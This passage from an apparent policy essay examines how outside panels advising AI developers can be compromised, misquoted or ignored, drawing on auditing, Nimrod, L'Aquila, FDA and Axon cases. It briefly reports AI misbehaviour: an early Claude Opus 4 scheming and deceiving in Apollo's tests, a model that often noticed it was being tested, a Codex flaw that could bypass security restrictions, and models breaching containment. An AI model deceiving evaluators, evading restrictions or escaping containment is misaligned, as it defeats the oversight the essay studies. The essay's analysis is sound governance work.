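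Their accounts differ. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and he pointed out that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and that senior people at OpenAI had supported the work.

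According to the letter, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department failed to do so, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. On this account, her case had nothing to do with outside reviewers.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to the statement printed by Financial Express. It gave no further details, citing employees' privacy. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not said whether it told the three researchers what the further breach was. He added that most outsiders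 who discussed the case believed the researchers.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reason both to dismiss someone who leaks secrets and to avoid discussing it in public. The three researchers have an obvious interest in how people see them. They had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow outside auditors' access. OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR in November, but on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

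The case could make panels' work more difficult whichever account is true, because employees will act on what they believe happened. In the earlier example, 30 random interviews among 200 staff had about an 81% chance of reaching at least one of the ten who knew of a serious problem. If five of those ten are too afraid to talk, the chance of reaching someone who will talk falls to about 56%. If eight are too afraid, it falls to about 28%. The interviews would still seem to go smoothly, so the panel would not know that anyone had kept quiet.

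Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and they asked it to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups. A panel should insist on such clarity before its first interview. The company could give the panel and the staff the same written rules on which topics and documents they may discuss and whom to ask when in doubt. It could also promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake in an authorised conversation, and let someone outside the employee's chain of management decide whether a mistake was honest. The company could still dismiss anyone who sold its secrets. If the company refuses, the panel should give less weight to the absence of complaints and say so in its opinion.

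### Independence and expertise

Strict independence rules may exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most researchers who can evaluate such systems work for the companies that build them. It also reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that those who stay in universities often rely on corporate partnerships for computing power. Hatheway sees this as a reason to build capacity outside the companies, and she opposed letting industry executives help design a government review of their own models.

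Others see more value in people with ties to AI companies. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers and has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage called the donors "people who know where the bodies are buried" and said they wanted more accountability, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. METR would have to refuse the same money. AVERI can more easily justify accepting it while designing and promoting audits than it could if it were judging one of the donors' employers.

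*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes combining independence with industry knowledge by giving people different roles. A core committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would draft the main report. Former employees could join it, but current employees and well-paid consultants could not. Specialised working groups of 15 to 20 people could each include up to three experts with industry ties, and a separate industry council would share what companies know. The UN did not follow the proposal to keep current industry employees off its main panel.

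A panel advising on one developer's model could use a stricter version, in which engineers from the developer and its rivals explain the system, answer questions and correct factual errors, but do not vote or draft the conclusions. Outsiders may not notice what an engineer leaves out, so at least one voting member should have recent experience building such systems, ideally at a company with no stake in the decision. In a small field, that person will probably have former colleagues at the developer or a rival, but this is a much milder conflict of interest than being employed by one of them.

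### What disclosure of interests can repair

Disclosure works best when only some members have a conflict. The earlier panel of nine had a median estimate of 3% for the risk of a serious incident. Suppose the panel reveals that the four lowest estimates came from members who own shares in the developer. Readers can set those estimates aside and see that the median of the other five (3, 5, 10, 20 and 40%) is 10%. The shareholders may still be right, but readers now know to look closely at their reasons. The panel can disclose these conflicts without naming anyone by marking which estimates came from members with a financial interest.

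If all nine members owned shares, readers would have no estimates from members without shares to compare theirs with. They would know that the estimates might be too low but not by how much. Disclosure also reveals little about jobs that members hope to get, and it doesn't make up for the absence of experts whom the company never invited.

Regulators, auditors and plants in Gujarat all knew about the auditors' conflict of interest and told researchers that the audits were unreliable, yet the false reports continued. The regulator had largely stopped using the reports. Reporting improved only after the researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. A panel should likewise bar members from voting if they currently draw a salary from the developer, hold its shares or have a pending job offer from it. If the panel can't fill its seats without them, it should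 report its factual findings and make no recommendation.

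## How does limited advice come to be read as approval, and what prevents it?

Even a panel with no ties to a developer cannot control how its advice is presented once other people start quoting it. Each person who passes the advice on shortens it, usually dropping the limits first, so a narrow opinion can turn into a general one without anyone lying.

In the imagined opinion of 5 June, six of seven members supported resuming a paused training run for up to 28 days with the package server disconnected. The next day, the company tells its staff that "an outside panel supports resuming the run", which leaves out the conditions and the dissent. A week later, it writes on its blog that "outside experts have examined our sandbox and our monitoring". This also omits the question the panel was asked, so readers can't tell that the panel was advising on a single run, or that it had read only a summary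 of the monitor tests. In September, the company launches the finished model and says that "independent experts examined its safeguards during development". The panel's advice expired in July and covered an earlier version. The panel never considered release, but customers may take its silence as assent. By the end of the year, a sales brochure lists only the panel members' names and universities.

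A fact-checker could go through these statements one by one and find nothing false in any of them.

### QinetiQ and the Nimrod safety case

QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, signed off a safety case for the Nimrod without having read the reports behind it. The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, for over 30 years. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and met a very hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have caught the danger and prevented the loss (executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

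BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that later destroyed XV230. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

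Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, contrary to the regulations. Anyone who read the reports carefully should have noticed the problems, but the project team did not read them carefully either, and later classed the fatal hazard as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

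An adviser's signature on a safety case is evidence that the case is sound only if the adviser might have refused to sign. Suppose an adviser who reads the reports would sign 90% of sound safety cases and 20% of seriously flawed ones. That adviser's signature would multiply the odds that a case is sound by 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2). An adviser who signs without reading would sign sound and flawed cases equally often, so their signature would leave the odds unchanged, but the project team could still cite it as an independent check.

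Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems and the project team bore "substantial" responsibility and that QinetiQ bore a share. Many people at all three organisations assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so a more careful adviser might have struggled to persuade them. But if QinetiQ had refused to sign, someone would at least have had to explain the open hazards. An AI panel can avoid QinetiQ's position by agreeing in writing what it will check and making clear that attending a meeting does not mean approval.

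The team's approach also made approval likely. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the team searched old documents for proof that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for gaps. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to discourage this. He also complained that auditors tended to look at the process and not the substance. A former railway inspector had similarly told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. If a panel has confirmed only that a developer followed its own procedure, it should say that it hasn't judged whether the procedure is any good.

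### L'Aquila

QinetiQ approved something it had not examined. In L'Aquila, Italy, by contrast, experts discussed a risk with some care, but residents heard a much simpler message.

Small tremors had shaken L'Aquila for months when the Major Risks Commission, which advises Italy's civil protection agency, met there on 31 March 2009. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, then head of the national geophysics institute, thought a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but would not rule one out. Claudio Eva, an earth physicist, pointed out that L'Aquila lies in a seismic zone, so nobody could promise that a large earthquake would not happen. This was scientifically reasonable, because a series of small tremors makes a large earthquake more likely than usual, but the chance on any given day is still low.

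Bernardo De Bernardinis, the agency's deputy head, gave the public a different message. He told a television interviewer there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure, a theory that seismologists reject. He gave the interview before the meeting but attributed the idea to the scientific community. Early on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Victims' relatives said such reassurances had persuaded many residents to stay in their homes, according to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*.

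The prosecution that followed was about the reassurance, although people often describe it as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* recounts that a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter in October 2012, after a 13-month trial. The judge, Marco Billi, gave his reasons in 943 pages. Physics World reported that he blamed the defendants for their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, the agency's head.

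In November 2014, the appeal judges cleared the six experts and cut the sentence of the official, De Bernardinis, from six years to two. The Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals a year later, according to INGV, the institute that Boschi had led. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). Another court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016 (ANSA, 2016). Even when a reassurance is plainly false, it is hard to prove afterwards what harm it did. In a later civil case, judges refused compensation to the families of seven young victims because they attributed the deaths to the victims' own "incautious conduct" and not to the commission's messages, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*.

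The defence had argued that the commission never endorsed the "no danger" claim and that informing the public was the officials' job. The first argument is convincing. The second may be right in law, but it is a poor rule for an advisory panel. The experts had five days to contradict De Bernardinis publicly, and two sentences would have been enough: "The tremors do not make a large earthquake less likely. We cannot rule one out." The courts eventually cleared the experts, but this did not help anyone who had relied on the interview.

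### The vocabulary of auditors

Financial auditors have worked on this problem for much longer than AI evaluators. They have standard terms for how much they checked and what they concluded, and an AI panel could state each term in plain words.

| Term | What the auditor means | How a panel might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | High but not absolute confidence, based on extensive checks | "We attacked the sandbox for five days and believe it is secure against the attacks we list." |
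| Limited assurance | Less confidence, based mainly on questions and analysis; nothing suggested a serious error | "We read a summary of the monitor tests and noticed nothing wrong." |
| Qualified opinion | The accounts are sound except for a specific problem or gap | "The safeguards meet the company's standard, except that we could not check who has access." |
| Adverse opinion | The accounts as a whole are seriously wrong | "The safeguards do not meet the standard." |
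| Disclaimer of opinion | The auditor could not get enough evidence to give any opinion | "We saw too little to advise." |

Some auditing terms mislead people who are not accountants. A qualified doctor is a competent one, so a "qualified opinion" can sound like a particularly good opinion. A "disclaimer" sounds like small print, but it means that the auditor has no opinion to give.

#### What readers understand

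The audit expectation gap is the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do. In a 1993 study in New Zealand, Brenda Porter attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to duties that the public could reasonably expect but that the standards did not require, and 16% to auditors who fell short of the standards. If an AI panel's gap looked similar, clearer wording would mostly help with the unreasonable expectations. To close the rest, the panel would have to do more work or do it better.

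Longer reports have a mixed record. In 1991, David Hatherly and colleagues gave MBA students either the short audit report then in use in Britain or an expanded one that explained the auditor's work. The expanded report changed the students' views on many points, but it also made them feel more positive about matters it did not address, which the researchers called a halo effect. In 2012, Anna Gold and colleagues tested the international standard audit report with auditors and users of accounts in Germany. Readers who got the full explanation of what auditors do were no closer to the auditors' own view than readers who got only the opinion.

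One reason may be that people don't read the explanations. In focus groups that Glen Gray and colleagues ran in the United States, users of company accounts tended to check whether the auditor's opinion was clean and which firm had signed it, and to skip the rest. A customer does much the same thing when looking for a respected evaluator's name in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks.

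Labels next to the information have worked better. In 2001, Frank Hodge gave MBA students a company's audited accounts together with an optimistic, unaudited letter from its president. When hyperlinks connected the two, the students more often mistook unaudited statements for audited ones and found them more credible. Clearly labeling which material was audited reduced the effect. Steven Kachelmeier and colleagues later found that when auditors singled out an uncertain part of the accounts, readers had less confidence in that part and blamed the auditors less if it later proved wrong. Specific warnings can therefore inform readers, but the reduced blame also gives a nervous panel a reason to issue too many.

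This evidence is indirect for frontier AI, because financial accounts are more standardised than model evaluations and most of the participants were students or finance professionals. But the experiments give little reason to expect that a longer methods section will prevent misunderstanding.

### How developers cite outside reviewers

OpenAI's response to the October pilot review cited the findings accurately but could still mislead readers. The Straits Times quoted the company as saying that the "findings helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system". But METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes for the flaws they found, one of which might have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. Someone who saw only OpenAI's sentence could easily think the reviewers had approved the strengthened safeguards.

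Anthropic was more forthcoming in May 2025, when it published Apollo Research's advice on an early version of Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card. Apollo had advised against using that version inside or outside the company because its tests found that the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic explained that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions and that it had since largely fixed the problem. Readers therefore had Apollo's judgement of an unreleased version, and mainly Anthropic's word that the released one was better. Developers have an obvious reason to point out when criticism is out of date, and they should also point out when praise is.

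In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. It added that the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Auditors would call this a disclaimer of opinion. Anthropic included the reason, but anyone who quoted only the preliminary finding would make it look like a clean result.

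GPT-5.6 Sol raises a different problem, because the developer and the reviewer relied partly on the same evidence. In June 2026, METR's standard method gave a time horizon (the length of task the model completes half the time) of 11.3 hours. That figure treated attempts as failures if METR had flagged the model's behaviour in them. Counting those attempts as successes raised the figure above 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR considered neither figure robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, partly because of other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that Sol did not reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The two conclusions are consistent, but a reader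 who treated them as fully independent might be counting some of OpenAI's evidence twice.

METR also disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. It had included the same note in its report on GPT-5. A fair citation of METR's findings should mention the approval, although the note is not evidence that OpenAI changed anything.

A model's name does not identify the version a reviewer tested. METR tested Sol, while OpenAI's July system card also covers two smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI published updates on Sol and Luna in August. In an earlier preview of the card, OpenAI said that it continually changes its models and that scores for older ones may differ slightly from those in previous cards. Readers would need to find out what changed before applying METR's June findings to the August models.

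### Audits as public relations

Scholars have worried for decades that audits can reassure people without making anything safer. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that audits can become rituals that produce comfort, because auditors often check an organisation's control systems rather than the work itself. In 2022, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu made a similar criticism of AI audits, using the term "audit-washing" for audits so poorly defined that they can hide problems and give a company credibility it hasn't earned.

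In January 2021, HireVue, which sells automated job assessments, announced that an outside audit had found its software to work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and disagreed. He wrote that the auditors had examined one particular use of the software, but not the facial analysis and performance predictions that critics objected to most. In his account, HireVue reported the auditors' conclusion but left out the limited question it answered, much as the imagined company did in its blog post.

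Mother Jones made a related complaint about OpenAI's November agreements, objecting that OpenAI and the assessors described their work as "collaborations" towards "shared standards". OpenAI was more careful in one respect in its own announcement. ITPro reported that it wrote that public reporting from independent assessments "can give people a clearer view" of how companies manage risk, which is a claim about future reports, as the assessments had barely begun. Announcing a review in advance also has a benefit, because the public can ask what happened if no report appears. Until a report appears, the assessors' names are evidence that OpenAI has agreed to some outside scrutiny, but not evidence about its models.

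### Remedies

A panel's best protection is probably a plain sentence about what its opinion does not establish, placed right beside the conclusion. Hodge's labels and the printed probability ranges from the climate experiments both worked because readers met them at the point where they might have gone wrong. The German experiment suggests that a general explanation elsewhere in the document would do much less. For the imagined training run, the panel could write:

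> Six of seven members supported resuming this training run for up to 28 days, with the package server disconnected. We did not assess whether the model is safe to use or release. This advice expires on 15 July at the latest.

The company could agree to quote these three sentences in full whenever it mentions the panel. The evidence for agreed wording comes mostly from health news. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the resulting news stories. When a press release exaggerated a claim about cause and effect, 81% of the stories did so too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The press releases may not have caused all of this difference, because exciting findings may have led everyone involved to exaggerate. A later randomised trial of more careful wording in press releases found no clear effect overall, partly because press offices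 often did not adopt it. When press releases included caveats, journalists tended to repeat them, and the caveats did not seem to reduce coverage. A panel should therefore write its own summary for journalists and publish it at the same time as the company's announcement.

US law limits how companies can quote experts in some settings. A company that quotes or summarises an expert's report in a registration statement for new shares must generally file the expert's written consent. Under the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, advertisers should not distort an expert's opinion by rewording it. It is unclear how far the guides would cover a system card, so a panel should put similar terms in its contract.

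If the company must agree to the wording, it could negotiate until the sentence is harmless, or withhold approval to delay criticism. The panel should write the sentence itself and let the company correct only factual errors. The company would still be free to disagree in its own words.

If someone still misquotes the panel, the panel needs the right to correct the record publicly without asking permission. If a correction needed the same kind of approval as METR's post on Sol, the company could delay the correction of its own mistake. Auditors in the United States have a stronger duty, because they must take steps to warn people relying on their report if they learn of facts that would have changed it and the client refuses to tell those people. A panel could correct the record briefly and without revealing anything confidential, for example by saying "Our advice covered one training run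 and does not support the company's statement about release."

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrections reduce the influence of false information but do not eliminate it. It therefore helps to correct misreadings quickly and to keep a permanent record that people can consult. METR keeps a dated public list of its model evaluations and its reviews of developers' risk assessments in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A panel could keep a similar list and mark each opinion as current, expired or withdrawn. A journalist could then check a company's claim about the panel's advice in a minute, without waiting for the panel to notice the claim.

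Automatic expiry has the least direct evidence behind it. No well-known experiment tests whether an expiry date changes how people read safety advice, and the focus groups suggest that many would overlook a date in the body of a report. The argument for expiry is mostly practical, because the company has to ask the panel to renew its advice, and the panel no longer has to prove that a change to the model matters before it can object to an old quotation. Under the Federal Trade Commission's guides, advertisers may similarly keep using an expert's endorsement only while they have good reason to believe that the expert still holds the view, and a material change to the product is one reason to ask again.

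Expiry also has to apply to the company's own publications. A blog post from June will still turn up in searches in December, so the contract should require the company to add a note to the post when the advice expires, saying when it expired and linking to any newer opinion.

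## Who must answer the panel's advice, and to whom does the panel answer?

A company can quote a panel's advice accurately and still ignore it. In the hypothetical case of 5 June, the panel supported resuming a training run only if the package server stayed disconnected. If the company reconnected the server a week later, the advice would expire, but the company would not have to explain to anyone why it had broken the condition.

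A duty to respond would oblige whoever receives the panel's advice to say publicly whether they followed it and why. The panel also has to account for its work, so that someone can check whether it examined what it said it had and whether its judgements turned out to be right. The company should not be the only judge of this, because it could use a bad review to punish the panel for criticism.

### OpenAI's reply to METR on gpt-oss

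One of the best-documented replies from a frontier developer concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download and modify such a model, and the developer can't take it back. OpenAI therefore tested whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the company's "High" threshold for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach it.

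METR (2025) was one of several outside reviewers of the testing method. OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations the company could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, marked six of them as highly urgent, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. It also listed the adopted and rejected recommendations in an appendix to the model card. This is close to what a duty to respond would require, and OpenAI did it voluntarily.

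OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight, with five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other 11. METR was also fairly generous in its count. It had asked for graphs showing how the model's biology and cybersecurity scores change when it gets more computing power to answer. OpenAI published such graphs for one evaluation, and METR counted the recommendation as implemented.

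The urgent recommendation that OpenAI met only in part was about the threshold. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, so a model's classification might depend largely on that one score. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and when METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It judged the newer model to be below the threshold without disclosing these thresholds or explaining how it had chosen them.

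This exchange suggests that a panel needs the right to publish its own assessment of the reply. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so it made METR remove a reference to differences between a draft paper and the published version. METR disclosed the edit and said its conclusions had not changed. But the post came out on 23 October, eleven weeks after the release, too late for anyone to use it to delay an irreversible decision.

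A useful reply would mark each recommendation as accepted, partly accepted or rejected, give the reason and name the person who decided. For accepted recommendations, it would also specify the evidence that will show the work is done. The panel could then add a line on whether it agrees.

### How often the FDA follows its committees

Frontier developers have received too little published advice for anyone to calculate how often they follow it. The FDA has received decades of published advice from its advisory committees. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval et al., 2023) compared 298 committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later decisions and found that they matched in 88% of cases.

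The FDA followed favourable committee votes much more often than unfavourable ones. When committees supported a drug's first approval, the FDA approved it in 142 of 147 cases (97%). When they opposed it, the FDA still approved the drug in 20 of 60 cases (33%).

The FDA and its committees would sometimes agree even if the agency ignored their advice, because both favour most of the drugs they consider. Committees supported 147 of these 207 drugs, and the FDA approved 162. If the votes and decisions were unrelated, they would still match about 62% of the time. For first approvals, they actually matched 88% of the time. Even that difference doesn't measure the committees' influence, because the agency and its committees look at the same evidence and would often reach the same conclusion separately.

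An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), covering 2008 to 2015, found that the FDA disagreed with its committees 22% of the time. The agency was more restrictive than the committee in three-quarters of those disagreements, which seems to conflict with the later finding. This may be partly because the FDA can reject a drug and approve it years later on new evidence, so the result depends on when researchers stop counting. An AI developer that advertises how often it follows advice should therefore state its cut-off date and report separately how often it went ahead after a panel said no.

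The best-known override shows why a developer should also give its reasons. In November 2020, ten members of an FDA committee voted that the main trial of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was not adequate evidence that the drug worked. One member was uncertain, and none voted in favour. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 and published its reasons. It relied on the drug's ability to reduce amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and used a faster approval route that it had not asked the committee to consider. Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, so he had a personal stake in the subject.

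Because the FDA had published its reasons, critics could see that it had changed the basis for approval. The committee had no chance to respond to the new argument before the decision. If a developer wants to go ahead for a reason the panel never considered, it should put that reason to the panel first, even if the panel has only a day or two to reply.

### From private advice to a power to delay

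A panel's influence over a decision can vary widely depending on who sees its advice and what the company must do before acting.

| Design | Candour | Speed | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Members and staff can speak freely, but the company can bury what they say | Fastest | The panel can't show that it objected |
| Published advice, no reply | Members may soften criticism; the public can read it | Little delay | The panel's position is clear, but the company can stay silent about its own |
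| Published advice with a required reply | The company has to give its reasons too, and may have lawyers write them | Depends on the deadline | Both sides are on record |
| Required reply before the company acts | Much the same | Adds a short, predictable delay | The company can't claim that it had no time to consider the advice |
| Power to delay or block | Staff may treat the panel as a regulator and say less to it | Can be slow | The panel shares responsibility for harm and for needless delay |

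Private advice works well while engineers are still looking for flaws, but it is a poor basis for public trust because outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed its panel's advice or overruled it.

Some governments already have to reply to published advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't regulate. When it makes a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. In Britain, the government has two months to respond to the recommendations in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), according to a notice on the publication.

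These deadlines are too long for many decisions about AI. The imagined company had paused its run for 32 days when the panel gave its advice, so waiting two months for a reply would nearly triple the pause. A two-day wait would lengthen it by about 6%. A developer can reply quickly to a clear list of conditions, especially if it has seen a draft. If it plans to reject a condition, it should explain why before it acts, because an explanation published after a model has escaped would come too late to protect anyone.

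Under American rules on research with human subjects, a university can't approve a study that its review board has rejected. The board must put its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. But universities usually appoint these boards themselves, and a veto over an AI company's decisions would do little good if the company chose panel members who wouldn't use it.

A power to block may also make members too cautious, because people will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely be able to prove that a delay was unnecessary. A limited hold would reduce this problem. The panel could, for example, delay a decision once, for up to ten working days, if it states in writing what it needs to find out. After that, the company could go ahead against the panel's advice, but a named executive would have to publish the reasons first.

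#### The options for compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar range of options for a related kind of body, compliance reviewers. They check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but don't judge whether the framework is good enough. When the paper appeared, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. One author worked at METR, which the paper names as a possible reviewer.

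The company can disclose nothing, announce that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned follow-up. If the reviewer finds violations, the company can proceed anyway, or delay certain actions until it complies in key areas or in all areas. The paper combines these and other choices into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
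| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | High-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Public disclosure | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
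| Response to violations | No delay | Delay until compliant in a few key areas | Delay until compliant in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package would give the public almost no reason for confidence. A company could commission it when things were going well, show the reviewer only high-level documents, announce that the review had happened and carry on whatever the result. Homewood and colleagues recognise most of these weaknesses but offer the package as a realistic start for companies that have never had such a review. They also argue that secrecy can make staff more open with reviewers.

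The stronger packages also have a loophole. The company could decide where it has failed to comply by selecting the findings it agrees with, and would then delay an action only when it accepts that there is a reason to. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company define the key areas, and the actions it would delay, before the review begins. It should also agree beforehand on who settles a dispute over a finding, ideally someone who does not report to the executives in charge of the release.

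Annual reviews are also poorly timed for advice on a particular model. Reviews held before a release or after a serious incident would come while the advice could still affect the decision. Companies are likely to resist reviews that can delay a release, as the paper notes, but that is a weak reason to avoid them.

### Do powerless advisers only provide cover?

Critics of advisory boards argue that a panel without power makes a company look responsible while changing nothing. The company can quote the panel's endorsements, keep any objections private and go ahead whatever the panel advises.

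The AI ethics board of Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, is a good test of this argument. In 2022, the board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones to stop school shootings. The board publicly objected. Within days, nine members resigned and Axon paused the project. One of them, Miles Brundage, later founded AVERI and co-wrote the paper on compliance reviews.

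The critics can point out that the vote did not stop the announcement. Axon also went well beyond the plan the board had rejected, because the drones would now be in schools, where people other than police might operate them. If the members had stayed and kept quiet, Axon could have gone on citing its ethics board as evidence of careful oversight.

But the board did have some influence. In 2019, Axon had accepted its advice not to put face recognition on police body cameras. In 2022, the members were free to disclose their vote and object in public, which made it much harder for the company to use the board to deflect criticism. Their resignations probably contributed to the pause, though the plan also caused a wider outcry and nobody can separate the two effects.

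Panel members who resign to get an answer can do so only once, and they lose their access. The colleagues who stay may be the ones least likely to object. If Axon had been required to reply to its board, it would have had to explain its disagreement while the members were still there to challenge the explanation.

The critics are right about advice that is secret or comes too late to matter. Before joining, members should ask what the company would do if they said no. If the company has already announced a release date and has no plan for delaying the release, the panel may still improve the safeguards, as METR improved OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. The panel should then describe its job as improving safeguards and refuse to let the company say that the panel advised on the release.

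### What the law required at the end of 2026

No law discussed here entitles a panel to a public reply if a developer convened it voluntarily. The laws and proposals of 2026 mostly concern auditors or regulators' own advisers.

#### The European Union

The EU gives scientific advisers the clearest legal role. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for classification as a systemic risk, a status that brings stricter duties. The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and include anything else the panel considers relevant.

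The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, after informing the board of member states' representatives. It can request documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Although the panel must give reasons for raising the alarm, Article 90 doesn't oblige the Commission to investigate, publish a reply or explain a decision not to act.

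The panel's members took up their posts in June 2026, and their early work has been more modest than issuing an alert. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Contributing questions to these requests may be more useful than publishing them in a report, because the Commission can fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers.

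#### Illinois and California

Illinois has gone furthest among American states on outside audits. Its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, the law will require the largest frontier developers to have independent auditors check every year whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

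Legal commentators disagree about whether Illinois officials will see the full audits. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive them, while the public gets redacted summaries. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* says the two offices will receive summarised and redacted reports. Officials who see only a summary can't check whether the developer removed an important finding.

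According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, private citizens can't sue under it, and penalties can reach $3 million per violation. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.6% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may well be the stronger deterrent.

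A provision that could help panels sooner takes effect in January 2027. It bans material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a safety framework. A developer might break this rule by turning a panel's narrow finding into a general claim of safety, although no court has tested it.

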